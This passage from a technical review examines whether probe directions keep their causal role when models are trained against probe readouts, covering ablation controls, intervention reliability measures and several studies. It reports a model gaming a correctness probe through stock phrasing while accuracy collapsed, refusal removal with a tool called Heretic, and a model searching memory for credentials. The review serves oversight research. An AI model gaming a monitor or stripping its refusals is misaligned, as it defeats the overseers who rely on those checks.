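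Ablating a direction can also change the behavior by damaging the model generally, even if the direction doesn't drive that behavior, particularly if training has made the model more fragile. As a control, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* ablates a direction that failed the paper's earlier validation checks. If that also changed the behavior, the ablation would be disturbing the model generally.

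Comparing a concept direction with random directions doesn't rule out an effect from a correlated concept. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) fitted a control direction by its usual method after scrambling the identity of the variable. In the model with the largest effect, the scrambled direction reproduced most of that effect. A control that matched only the geometry of the original direction would not have revealed this problem.

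### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scores an intervention on how thoroughly it changes the target concept (completeness) and how little it changes other concepts (selectivity). It measures both with validation probes trained on separate data from the probes used to intervene.

Completeness depends on the distance between the validation probe's output and the intended result. The distance δ is total variation, which for two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences. When an intervention replaces one value of a concept with another, the new value should have a probability of 1, and completeness is 1 − δ. When it removes a concept with k possible values, each should end up with a probability of 1/k, and completeness is

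1 − [k/(k − 1)]δ.

Selectivity is 1 − δ′/m, where δ′ is how far the probe's output for another concept moves and m is the furthest it could move. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

For example, if removal leaves the probe's probabilities for a two-value concept at 0.8 and 0.2, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4. If the same intervention changes the probe's probabilities for another concept from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. Reliability is then 0.53.

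Canby and colleagues tested six methods on how BERT matches verbs to subjects. The target concept was whether the subject was singular or plural, and the other concept was the number of a different noun just before the verb. The table gives each method's scores in the final layer, at the strength that made it most reliable:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
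| AlterRep | Replaces the value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces the value, using a nonlinear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Same | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Same | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP (iterative nullspace projection) | Removes the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. More reliable methods generally changed BERT's answers more, and most settings of AlterRep reversed nearly all of them.

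The low scores for removal may be partly due to the measure. Every real subject is singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on an activation with no grammatical number, and they may not assign equal probabilities to singular and plural when given one. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they see it as a flaw in the idea of removing a concept and prefer interventions that replace its value.

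Each score should be similar in the original and trained models if their results are to be compared. If erasure has a completeness of 0.9 in the original model and 0.4 in the trained one, its effect may be smaller in the trained model only because more of the concept remains. The refit check after ablation would catch a large gap in completeness, and measuring selectivity also checks for damage to other concepts. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

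### Calibrating the tests with a planted loss

The most direct way to learn what a test can detect is to create a loss of known size. Nobody appears to have published this calibration for a concept direction's causal role, so what follows is a proposal. Immediately after the layer that the probe reads, the researcher inserts the operation

h_later = h − (1 − k)(u·h − m)u,

where m is the average readout and k is the share of the signal that remains. The probe still reads h, so its readout and AUROC don't change at all. The later layers receive h_later. With k = 1 nothing changes, and with k = 0 they receive the same value along u for every input.

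In the Lisbon example, the false and true statements have readouts of 2 and 5. With m = 3.5 and k = 0.5, the later layers receive 2.75 and 4.25 instead. Patching the true value into the false statement before this operation raises B by 1.5 instead of 3. Ablation and steering should also lose half their effect if the response is roughly linear. Swapping values between the altered and original models should show the same gap between readouts but half the response.

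The researcher can repeat each test at several values of k, with fresh prompts each time. Plotting the measured retained share against k shows whether the test overestimates or underestimates losses. The largest k at which the test detects the loss in at least 80 percent of repetitions is the test's detection limit for that model, concept and number of prompts.

A harder version imitates a model that has switched to another copy of the concept. The researcher sets k to 0, freezes all layers up to the probe, and trains the later layers to reproduce the original answers. This training can't restore the signal along u at the probed layer, so the signal's true retained share is 0 even if the model behaves normally. The researcher can't use a k between 0 and 1, because training could undo the loss by amplifying the weakened signal.

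Earlier work has done parts of this. Liu and Chen planted pathways to calibrate how often an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason, but they didn't weaken a direction that the model uses. *InterpBench* (2024) provides more than 80 small transformers with known internal circuits for testing interpretability methods.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) comes closer by using positive controls to check how sensitive an ablation test is. The test checks whether removing a feature hurts the model's predictions about one concept more than its other predictions. Across four combinations of model and layer, between 24 and 58 percent of the features that seemed to represent a concept passed. Without knowing the test's sensitivity, a researcher can't tell whether the other features have no specific effect or have one that the test missed. Training could also change the test's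 sensitivity, so researchers should calibrate it on both the original and the trained model, using a direction known to affect each one.

### Blind spots and false alarms

In this table, a blind spot is a way a test can miss a role the direction still has, and a false alarm is a way a test can find a role the direction doesn't have in normal use.

| Test | Blind spots | False alarms | Useful checks |
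|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating u | A backup takes over, the signal also travels through other layers or tokens, or the behavior is saturated | The ablation damages the model, or u overlaps with another signal that the task needs | Remove the value in steps, ablate several layers, and compare with variance-matched and shuffled-label directions |
| Erasing the concept | Nonlinear or incomplete erasure leaves information that the model can use | Erasure removes correlated concepts or too many dimensions | Measure completeness and selectivity in both models |
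| Patching between inputs | The inputs barely differ along u, or the answer depends on several tokens at once | The patch works through a dormant pathway | Patch the whole activation, and limit later neurons to their normal ranges |
| Swapping values between checkpoints | The direction has moved | The mixed activation is one that neither model produces | Refit the direction, and swap values along random directions |
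| Steering | The push has the wrong sign or fades in later layers, or the behavior is saturated | A large push engages parts of the network that normal inputs don't | Measure log-odds at small strengths, steer several layers, and use shuffled-label directions |

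## What tests before and after training have found

As of early December 2026, only one published project appears to have intervened along a rewarded direction in the same model both before and after training on that direction's readout. It used a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles. Other studies trained on a readout but intervened on something else, or intervened only before training. Studies of ordinary training, where nobody rewards a readout, help show how often a direction's influence changes without that reward.

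### A correctness probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) ran this test for a Stanford course in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They gave arithmetic puzzles to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Each puzzle has three or four whole numbers and a target, and the model has to write an equation that uses each number once to reach the target. A short program checks the answer.

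They started from a version that someone else had fine-tuned on the task and trained it for 100 steps of reinforcement learning, using the checker's result as the reward. They then fitted a logistic regression probe at layer 16, on the token that ends the model's reasoning. With an AUROC of 0.98, the probe predicted whether the answer that followed would be correct. Using it to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 percent, so the probe was clearly useful when nothing was trained against it.

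Next, they trained the model for another 100 steps with the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer as the only reward. The probe read a copy of the model that they refreshed from the latest checkpoint every round, and no gradient passed through the probe.

| Training step | Probe's average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
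| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

As the probe score rose, accuracy hardly changed for about 30 steps and then collapsed. A second run skipped the 100 steps of training on correct answers and started from the fine-tuned model. Its probe score rose from 0.47 to 0.99 while its accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

Yeung and Ramaswamy traced the second run's failure to writing style. They counted how many of seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "let me" and "step by step", appeared in each piece of reasoning. In the model trained on correct answers, 15 percent of the reasoning contained at least three kinds, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After training on the probe, all of the reasoning contained at least three kinds, and the correlation was 0.03. The probe had learned partly from a writing style that correlated with correctness, and the reward taught the model to write in that style.

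### Did the rewarded direction become causal?

Yeung and Ramaswamy tested the direction's influence by shifting the model's activations along it at the token that ends the reasoning, then letting the model write its answer. They measured the shift in multiples of the average activation length and compared its effect with that of an equal shift in a random direction. They ran the test before training on the probe and again at the end of the first run.

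They also tested a direction that they had not rewarded. It came from a probe fitted on tokens where the model expresses confidence, such as "this works". This direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.70 and was almost perpendicular to the rewarded one, with a cosine of 0.04. The table gives the accuracy of the answers in all three experiments:

| Size of push | Before: rewarded direction | Before: random | After: rewarded direction | After: random | After: unrewarded direction | After: random, second test |
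|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.577 | – | 0.237 | – | 0.278 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.639 | 0.253 | 0.211 | 0.284 | 0.299 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.577 | 0.253 | 0.170 | 0.242 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.515 | 0.546 | 0.175 | 0.227 | 0.294 | 0.294 |

Before training on the probe, the gap between the rewarded direction and the random one ranged from −7 to +2 percentage points. Afterwards, it was +8.3 points at size 1, while the gap for the unrewarded direction was −1.5 points. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training gave the rewarded direction a partial causal role it didn't have before, and that the effect was specific to that direction, but the numbers are too noisy to support this.

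Most of the 8.3-point gap comes from the random push, which lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, from 0.237 to 0.170. Pushing along the rewarded direction raised it by only 1.6 points, to 0.253. The 0.170 looks unusually low, and not like a reliable measure of the damage a push does. The comparison could still be fair if any push of that size lowered accuracy by about 6.7 points and the rewarded direction made up the loss, but other random pushes did less damage. One twice as large lowered accuracy by only 1 point, and in the second test on the same model, one of size 1 lowered it by 2 points.

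The sample was also small. Yeung and Ramaswamy report 97 pieces of reasoning for the test before training but no number for the test after it. The later accuracies match fractions of 194, which suggests two outcomes for each of 97 pieces. If all 194 outcomes are independent, the gap has a standard error of 4.1 points and is 2.0 standard errors wide. If the two outcomes for each piece always agree, the effective sample is 97 and the gap is 1.4 standard errors wide. Testing three sizes raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to about 2.4 standard errors, which the gap doesn't reach in either case. At size 2, the rewarded direction did 5.2 points worse than the random one.

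The range from −7 to +2 points is also just the lowest and highest of three estimates, not a proper margin of error. At size 1, the gap before training was 2.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −12 to +16. The gap after training, 8.3 points, is well inside that interval. The gap changed by 6.2 points, or 0.7 to 0.8 standard errors. Detecting a change of that size 80 percent of the time would take about 1,700 separate pieces of reasoning per condition, by the power formula given earlier. A retained share would be meaningless here because the effect before training was indistinguishable from zero.

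The claim that the effect is specific to the rewarded direction has the same problem. The gaps for the rewarded and unrewarded directions differ by 9.8 points, which is 1.1 to 1.6 standard errors. Even without any push, the same model's accuracy differed by 4.1 points between the two tests.

Accuracy may be the wrong outcome to measure. The push comes after the model has finished its reasoning, when it is probably too late to fix an arithmetic mistake, so the null result before training is weak evidence that the direction had no influence. After training, a high readout no longer meant a correct answer, so a direction that had gained influence might affect the form of the answer rather than its accuracy. In the run that Yeung and Ramaswamy steered, the model had learned to write many answers in a row. Counting the answers after each push would have tested whether the direction now controlled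 that habit.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also trained two models using the probe in safer ways. For one, they multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, so a wrong answer could never earn more than a tenth of the full reward. For the other, they used the probe to choose which four of eight attempts the model learned from. First-answer accuracy was 61.1 percent for the first model and 59.8 percent for the second, compared with 58.3 percent for training with the checker's reward alone. Neither difference was significant when they counted one attempt per puzzle. These models would be better subjects for a causal test, because training influenced by the probe did not ruin their performance, but Yeung and Ramaswamy do not report steering either one.

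### Changed text and changed processing

Because the probe read an up-to-date copy of the model, its score could have risen from 0.45 to 0.99 through different text, different activations on the same text, or both. A researcher can separate the two by having the original model read what the trained model wrote. The change in the average readout is then the sum of two parts:

- **Text:** the original model's readout on the new text, minus its readout on the old text.
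- **Processing:** the trained model's readout on the new text, minus the original model's readout on the same text.

Suppose the average readout is 1.0 when the original model reads its own answers and 0.4 when the trained model reads its own. If the original model's readout on the trained model's answers is 0.5, then 0.5 of the 0.6 drop comes from the text and 0.1 from the processing.

A large change in processing means the trained model represents the same text differently along u, which is a good reason to swap values between checkpoints. u could still have lost its causal role even if the change is small, because later layers may respond differently to the same readout.

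### Training against harmfulness and honesty probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports much larger changes in behavior, from a loss that does pass through the probes. The table gives average harmfulness on 40 held-out harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, for models trained against a single linear probe:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusal |
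|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Fixed probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Probe updated after every step | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| New probe fitted after every step | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In the honesty experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes that they kept updating. They used 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark to measure how often the model's answers under pressure were consistent with its stated beliefs. The rate rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, to 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes and to 0.75 with a set of linear ones. Each gain has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. But the gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers selected checkpoints for their honesty on the same prompts. The answers stayed coherent, unlike many in the harmfulness experiments.

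Fresh probes could detect dishonesty almost as well after training as before. On held-out examples of instructed lying, their AUROC was 0.99 before training and 0.98 to 0.99 after. On MASK, where training had reduced dishonesty, it was 0.73 before training, 0.72 after training with one probe, and 0.69 after training with the nonlinear set. The probes were not very accurate on MASK even before training.

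The paper includes one causal intervention on the trained models, using Heretic, a public tool that estimates a model's refusal directions from harmful and harmless prompts and removes them. It tries 200 settings and keeps the one that leaves the fewest refusals without changing the model too much on other prompts. On the standard version of Llama 3 8B, which normally refuses harmful requests, Heretic raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76. In the models trained against updated probes, harmfulness changed by only −0.03 to +0.07.

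This tests the refusal directions, not the harmfulness direction, whose readout the training penalized. At the checkpoints tested, explicit refusals made up at most 1 percent of the trained models' responses. The models instead avoided harm by changing the subject, giving useless instructions or writing broken text. Heretic searches for the fewest refusals, so it had almost none to remove. The small changes show that the models' harmlessness doesn't depend on the directions Heretic found, but they aren't evidence about whether it depends on the harmfulness direction.

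Results were less consistent for the models whose probes the researchers refitted from scratch after every step. Removing the refusal directions raised harmfulness by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of these four models and lowered it by 0.02 in the other. The three models' harmlessness therefore depended partly on directions that the tool could find. It is unknown whether those directions overlap with the probes' directions.

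The missing test needs no new training, because the researchers have released their checkpoints. Someone could refit the harmfulness direction in a model trained against updated probes, ablate it and see whether harmful answers return. If the model answers a request for a bomb with a harmless recipe because it represents the request as harmful along this direction, the ablation should make it more likely to comply. For a model trained against a fixed probe, someone could undo the shift along the frozen direction. If its answers stay equally harmful, training had moved its activations along a direction that has little effect on its later layers.

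Any such result would apply only to the checkpoint tested. When the researchers fine-tuned four of the trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, the safety gains disappeared. Harmfulness in one model rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama model stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

### A large behavioral change from a direction with little influence

Results in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) suggest that improved behavior is not good evidence that the rewarded direction controls that behavior. Rupa and Andy studied how to make a model forget text it has memorized, such as the opening of a common software license.

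In one study, whose main model was the six-layer Pythia-70M, researchers fitted a probe to tell memorized passages from paraphrases the model had not memorized, and tested it on a passage left out of the fitting. They then ablated the probe's direction at the fourth layer. The probe's advantage over a control comparison at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model continued to recite the passages. The average log-probability per memorized token fell by at most 0.12, equivalent to a drop of about 11% in a token's probability.

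Rupa and Andy then trained the model to give memorized passages and their paraphrases the same readout. For each pair i and layer d, the main term of the loss is

(u_d · (h_memorized,i − h_paraphrase,i))²,

averaged over all the pairs and all six layers. They refitted each direction every 25 steps, and a second term kept the model's predictions on ordinary text close to what they had been. After this training, the log-probability of memorized tokens had fallen by 3.25, which multiplies each token's probability by about 0.04. The drop is 28 times the largest one from ablation.

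Part of the difference may arise because the ablation changed only one layer. The probe's signal partly recovered by the sixth, so ablating at all six layers at once would be a fairer comparison. The other likely reason is that a weight update that reduces the difference along u also changes the activations in other ways. When Rupa and Andy penalized the whole difference between the activations, using the same penalty weight, the log-probability of memorized tokens fell even further, by 5.44. The log-probability of other text also fell much more, by 1.78 compared with 0.055 when they penalized only the probe's direction.

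Training on a readout can therefore change a behavior a great deal even if ablating the readout's direction before training changes that behavior very little. A developer can't tell from the behavioral change alone whether the direction ever had a causal role. Rupa and Andy did not repeat the ablation on the trained model, so it isn't clear whether the direction had more or less influence after training.

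#### When a readout reverses

A newly fitted probe at the last layer of the trained model misclassified every held-out passage. Rupa and Andy point out that reversing the probe's sign would classify every passage correctly, so an accuracy of zero is not evidence of forgetting. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. The same reasoning applies to AUROC, where 0.02 is as informative as 0.98.

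But testing on a passage left out of the fitting can itself produce a reversal. Suppose the readouts of three memorized passages differ from those of their paraphrases by +2, −1 and −1. The average difference is zero, so the three pairs share no signal. If we leave out the first pair, the other two average −1, and a probe fitted to them gets the first pair wrong. If we leave out either of the others, the remaining two average +0.5, and the probe again gets the omitted pair wrong.

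Training that pushes all the differences toward zero could leave small positive and negative differences like these. Reversing the probe's sign would then work on the passages in the pool but fail on a new one. Rupa and Andy had only a few passages for this model, so the effect could be large. A researcher could check this by fitting a probe on the whole pool, fixing its sign and testing it on memorized passages from outside the pool.

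### When nobody rewards a readout

*The Obfuscation Atlas* found that activations can drift during reinforcement learning with or without a penalty from a detector. Ordinary training can also change how strongly a direction affects behavior, or how often the model uses it. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues compared GPT-2 Medium before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, in this case the less toxic one. The vectors that promote toxic words were almost unchanged, but the model had learned to avoid activating them. When the researchers made these vectors easier to activate, the toxicity returned.

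Steering along one of those vectors could therefore still work after training, even though the vector no longer had much effect in normal use. In the terms used for patching, u·Δ had shrunk while the later layers' response w·u remained, so a researcher who only steered the model would miss the change.

#### Features whose effects changed

Anthropic also found changes in influence, according to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers took transcripts of the model misbehaving, cut each one off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained and the final model continue it. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user asked were more common in the final model, while deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common. When the researchers looked for internal causes, they found that the effects of individual features "often changed over the course of post-training".

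This is direct evidence that a feature's causal role can shift during training. It also weakens the case for explaining new behavior by looking for features that became more active, because a feature can be as active as before and still affect the final model differently. The researchers found no clear correlation between how strongly a feature influenced the behavior and how much its activity had changed. But the system card doesn't report how many features changed or by how much, so developers can't use the finding to estimate how large a shift to expect when training doesn't reward a readout.

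The same system card also describes a transcript in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Steering toward a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model began to refuse. Steering away from the feature also reduced it, because the model went back to ordinary methods. A single strong push would therefore suggest that the feature suppresses the search or promotes it, depending on the direction. If training changed the strength at which refusal takes over, a test at one fixed strength could even give opposite results before and after training. This is another reason to compare whole curves of behavior against steering strength and to record refusals separately.

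#### Directions that barely moved

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports far less movement than Nabi found. It fitted directions for three concepts, including taking shortcuts, in a model before and after reinforcement learning on coding problems. Two versions were trained, one with an opportunity to cheat and one without. In both versions, each direction had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the one fitted before training. Nabi's average was about 0.45, but the model, concept and training run were all different, so comparing the two results doesn't show what makes a direction move.

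The paper concludes that directions from the original model are still valid for analyzing the trained ones. That is reasonable for reading a concept, but not for assuming that its causal role is unchanged. The high cosine does make a causal test easier to interpret. By the earlier c² rule, ablating the original direction should have about 98 percent of the effect of ablating the new one, so the direction's movement during training could hardly explain a large drop in the effect of ablating it.

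#### Refusal that returned without its direction

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, started from models in which they had already weakened or removed a direction. They took five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and built the ablation of the refusal direction into the weights. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and d is the refusal direction, the full edit is

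W′ = W − d(dᵀW),

after which W′ can't write anything along d. They used this edit for the three Llama models and a partial, layer-by-layer version for the other two. They then fine-tuned each model on ordinary data, about 0.1 percent of which consisted of refusals, and separately trained each one with reinforcement learning from a reward model.

| Stage | Average refusal rate on harmful requests |
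|---|---|
| Original models | 0.90 |
| After the edit | 0.06 |
| After the edit and fine-tuning | 0.61 |
| After the edit and reinforcement learning | 0.07 |

Fine-tuning undid 69 percent of the edit's effect on behavior, while reinforcement learning undid about 2 percent. The two kinds of training used different data, so the gap may not come from the training method. The same fine-tuning raised the unedited models' refusal rate only from 0.90 to 0.94, so the large increase in the edited models came from recovering the lost behavior.

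The weights, however, hardly recovered. Glass and colleagues compared the length of dᵀW before the edit, after it and after training, and found that training had restored 0.4 percent of the lost length on average and never more than 2 percent. Training changed the weights almost three times as much along d as along a random direction, but mostly in a pattern unrelated to the original one. Glass and colleagues infer that the models learned other ways to refuse, and expect that removing d again would not stop the refusals.

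Glass and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. A test is needed because the length of dᵀW measures how strongly a matrix could write along d over all possible inputs, but the readout also depends on how well dᵀW lines up with the inputs the matrix actually receives. If dᵀW is short but lines up perfectly with the signal for a harmful request, the matrix can write as much along d as it would if dᵀW were 50 times longer and had a cosine of 0.02 with the signal. Comparing the readouts of harmful and harmless requests along d would show whether the signal had returned, and ablating d while the fine-tuned model runs would show whether the model depends on d.

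If this explanation is right, ordinary fine-tuning can rebuild a behavior along new directions even from data that rarely mentions it. A developer who rewarded a readout and then fine-tuned the model on something else would have to repeat the causal test after the fine-tuning.

#### Neurons in base and chat models

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) looked at individual neurons instead of directions. It compared eight pairs of Llama and Qwen models, each a base model and the chat model trained from it. In each model, the researchers found the 0.1 percent of neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts and set those neurons to zero.

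In the chat models, this usually cut refusals by more than half. For Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate fell from 87 to 2 percent, while the smallest drop in any chat model was from 90 to 58 percent. In the base models, Herring and colleagues saw shifts in content but no meaningful change in refusals. They conclude that the neurons already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts before chat training, and that this training makes them control whether the model refuses.

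The base models had little refusal to lose, however. Six of the eight refused fewer than 15 percent of the harmful prompts to begin with. Log-odds allow a fairer comparison, at least for the two largest pairs:

| Model | Refusals, normal run | Refusals, neurons off | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 12.1% | 3.0% | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 72.7% | 12.1% | −3.0 |
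| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 35.4% | 21.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, chat | 65.7% | 5.1% | −3.6 |

By this measure, the neurons had about twice as much influence in the Llama chat model as in its base model, and about five times as much in the Qwen chat model as in its base model. These ratios are rough because they come from around 100 prompts per model. They are more consistent with chat training strengthening a role the neurons already had than with it creating that role.

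Herring and colleagues also chose the neurons separately in each model. The neurons chosen in the chat model may not be the ones that distinguished harmful prompts in the base model, so the comparison doesn't show that any given neuron changed its function. Because the chat model inherits the base model's neurons, researchers could instead switch off the same set in both. Tests of directions involve the same choice between reusing the original direction (frozen) and finding a new one after training (refitted).

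### What each study measured

| Study | Training | What it measured | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Reinforcement learning with a correctness probe as the reward | The effect of steering on accuracy before and after, with random and unrewarded directions | Ablation or patching, effects on writing style, and a control run without the probe |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | A loss through harmfulness or honesty probes | Behavior, the AUROC of refitted probes, and the effect of removing refusal directions | Any intervention along the probes' own directions |
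| Rupa and Andy | A loss on the readout of a memorization probe | Ablation at one layer before training, and recitation before and after | Ablation after training, and ablation at all layers together |
| Anthropic | Ordinary training of Claude Mythos Preview | Changes in the causal effects of features | The role of a direction whose readout was rewarded |
| *From Rebound to Remedy* | Reinforcement learning on code, with and without a chance to cheat | The cosine between old and new concept directions | Whether the stable cosines come with stable influence |
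| Glass and colleagues | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after removing or weakening a direction | Refusal rates, and how much of the weight edit survived | Whether the recovered refusals still depend on the direction |
| Herring and colleagues | Chat training of base models | The effect of switching off neurons chosen separately in each model | The effect of switching off the same neurons in both models |
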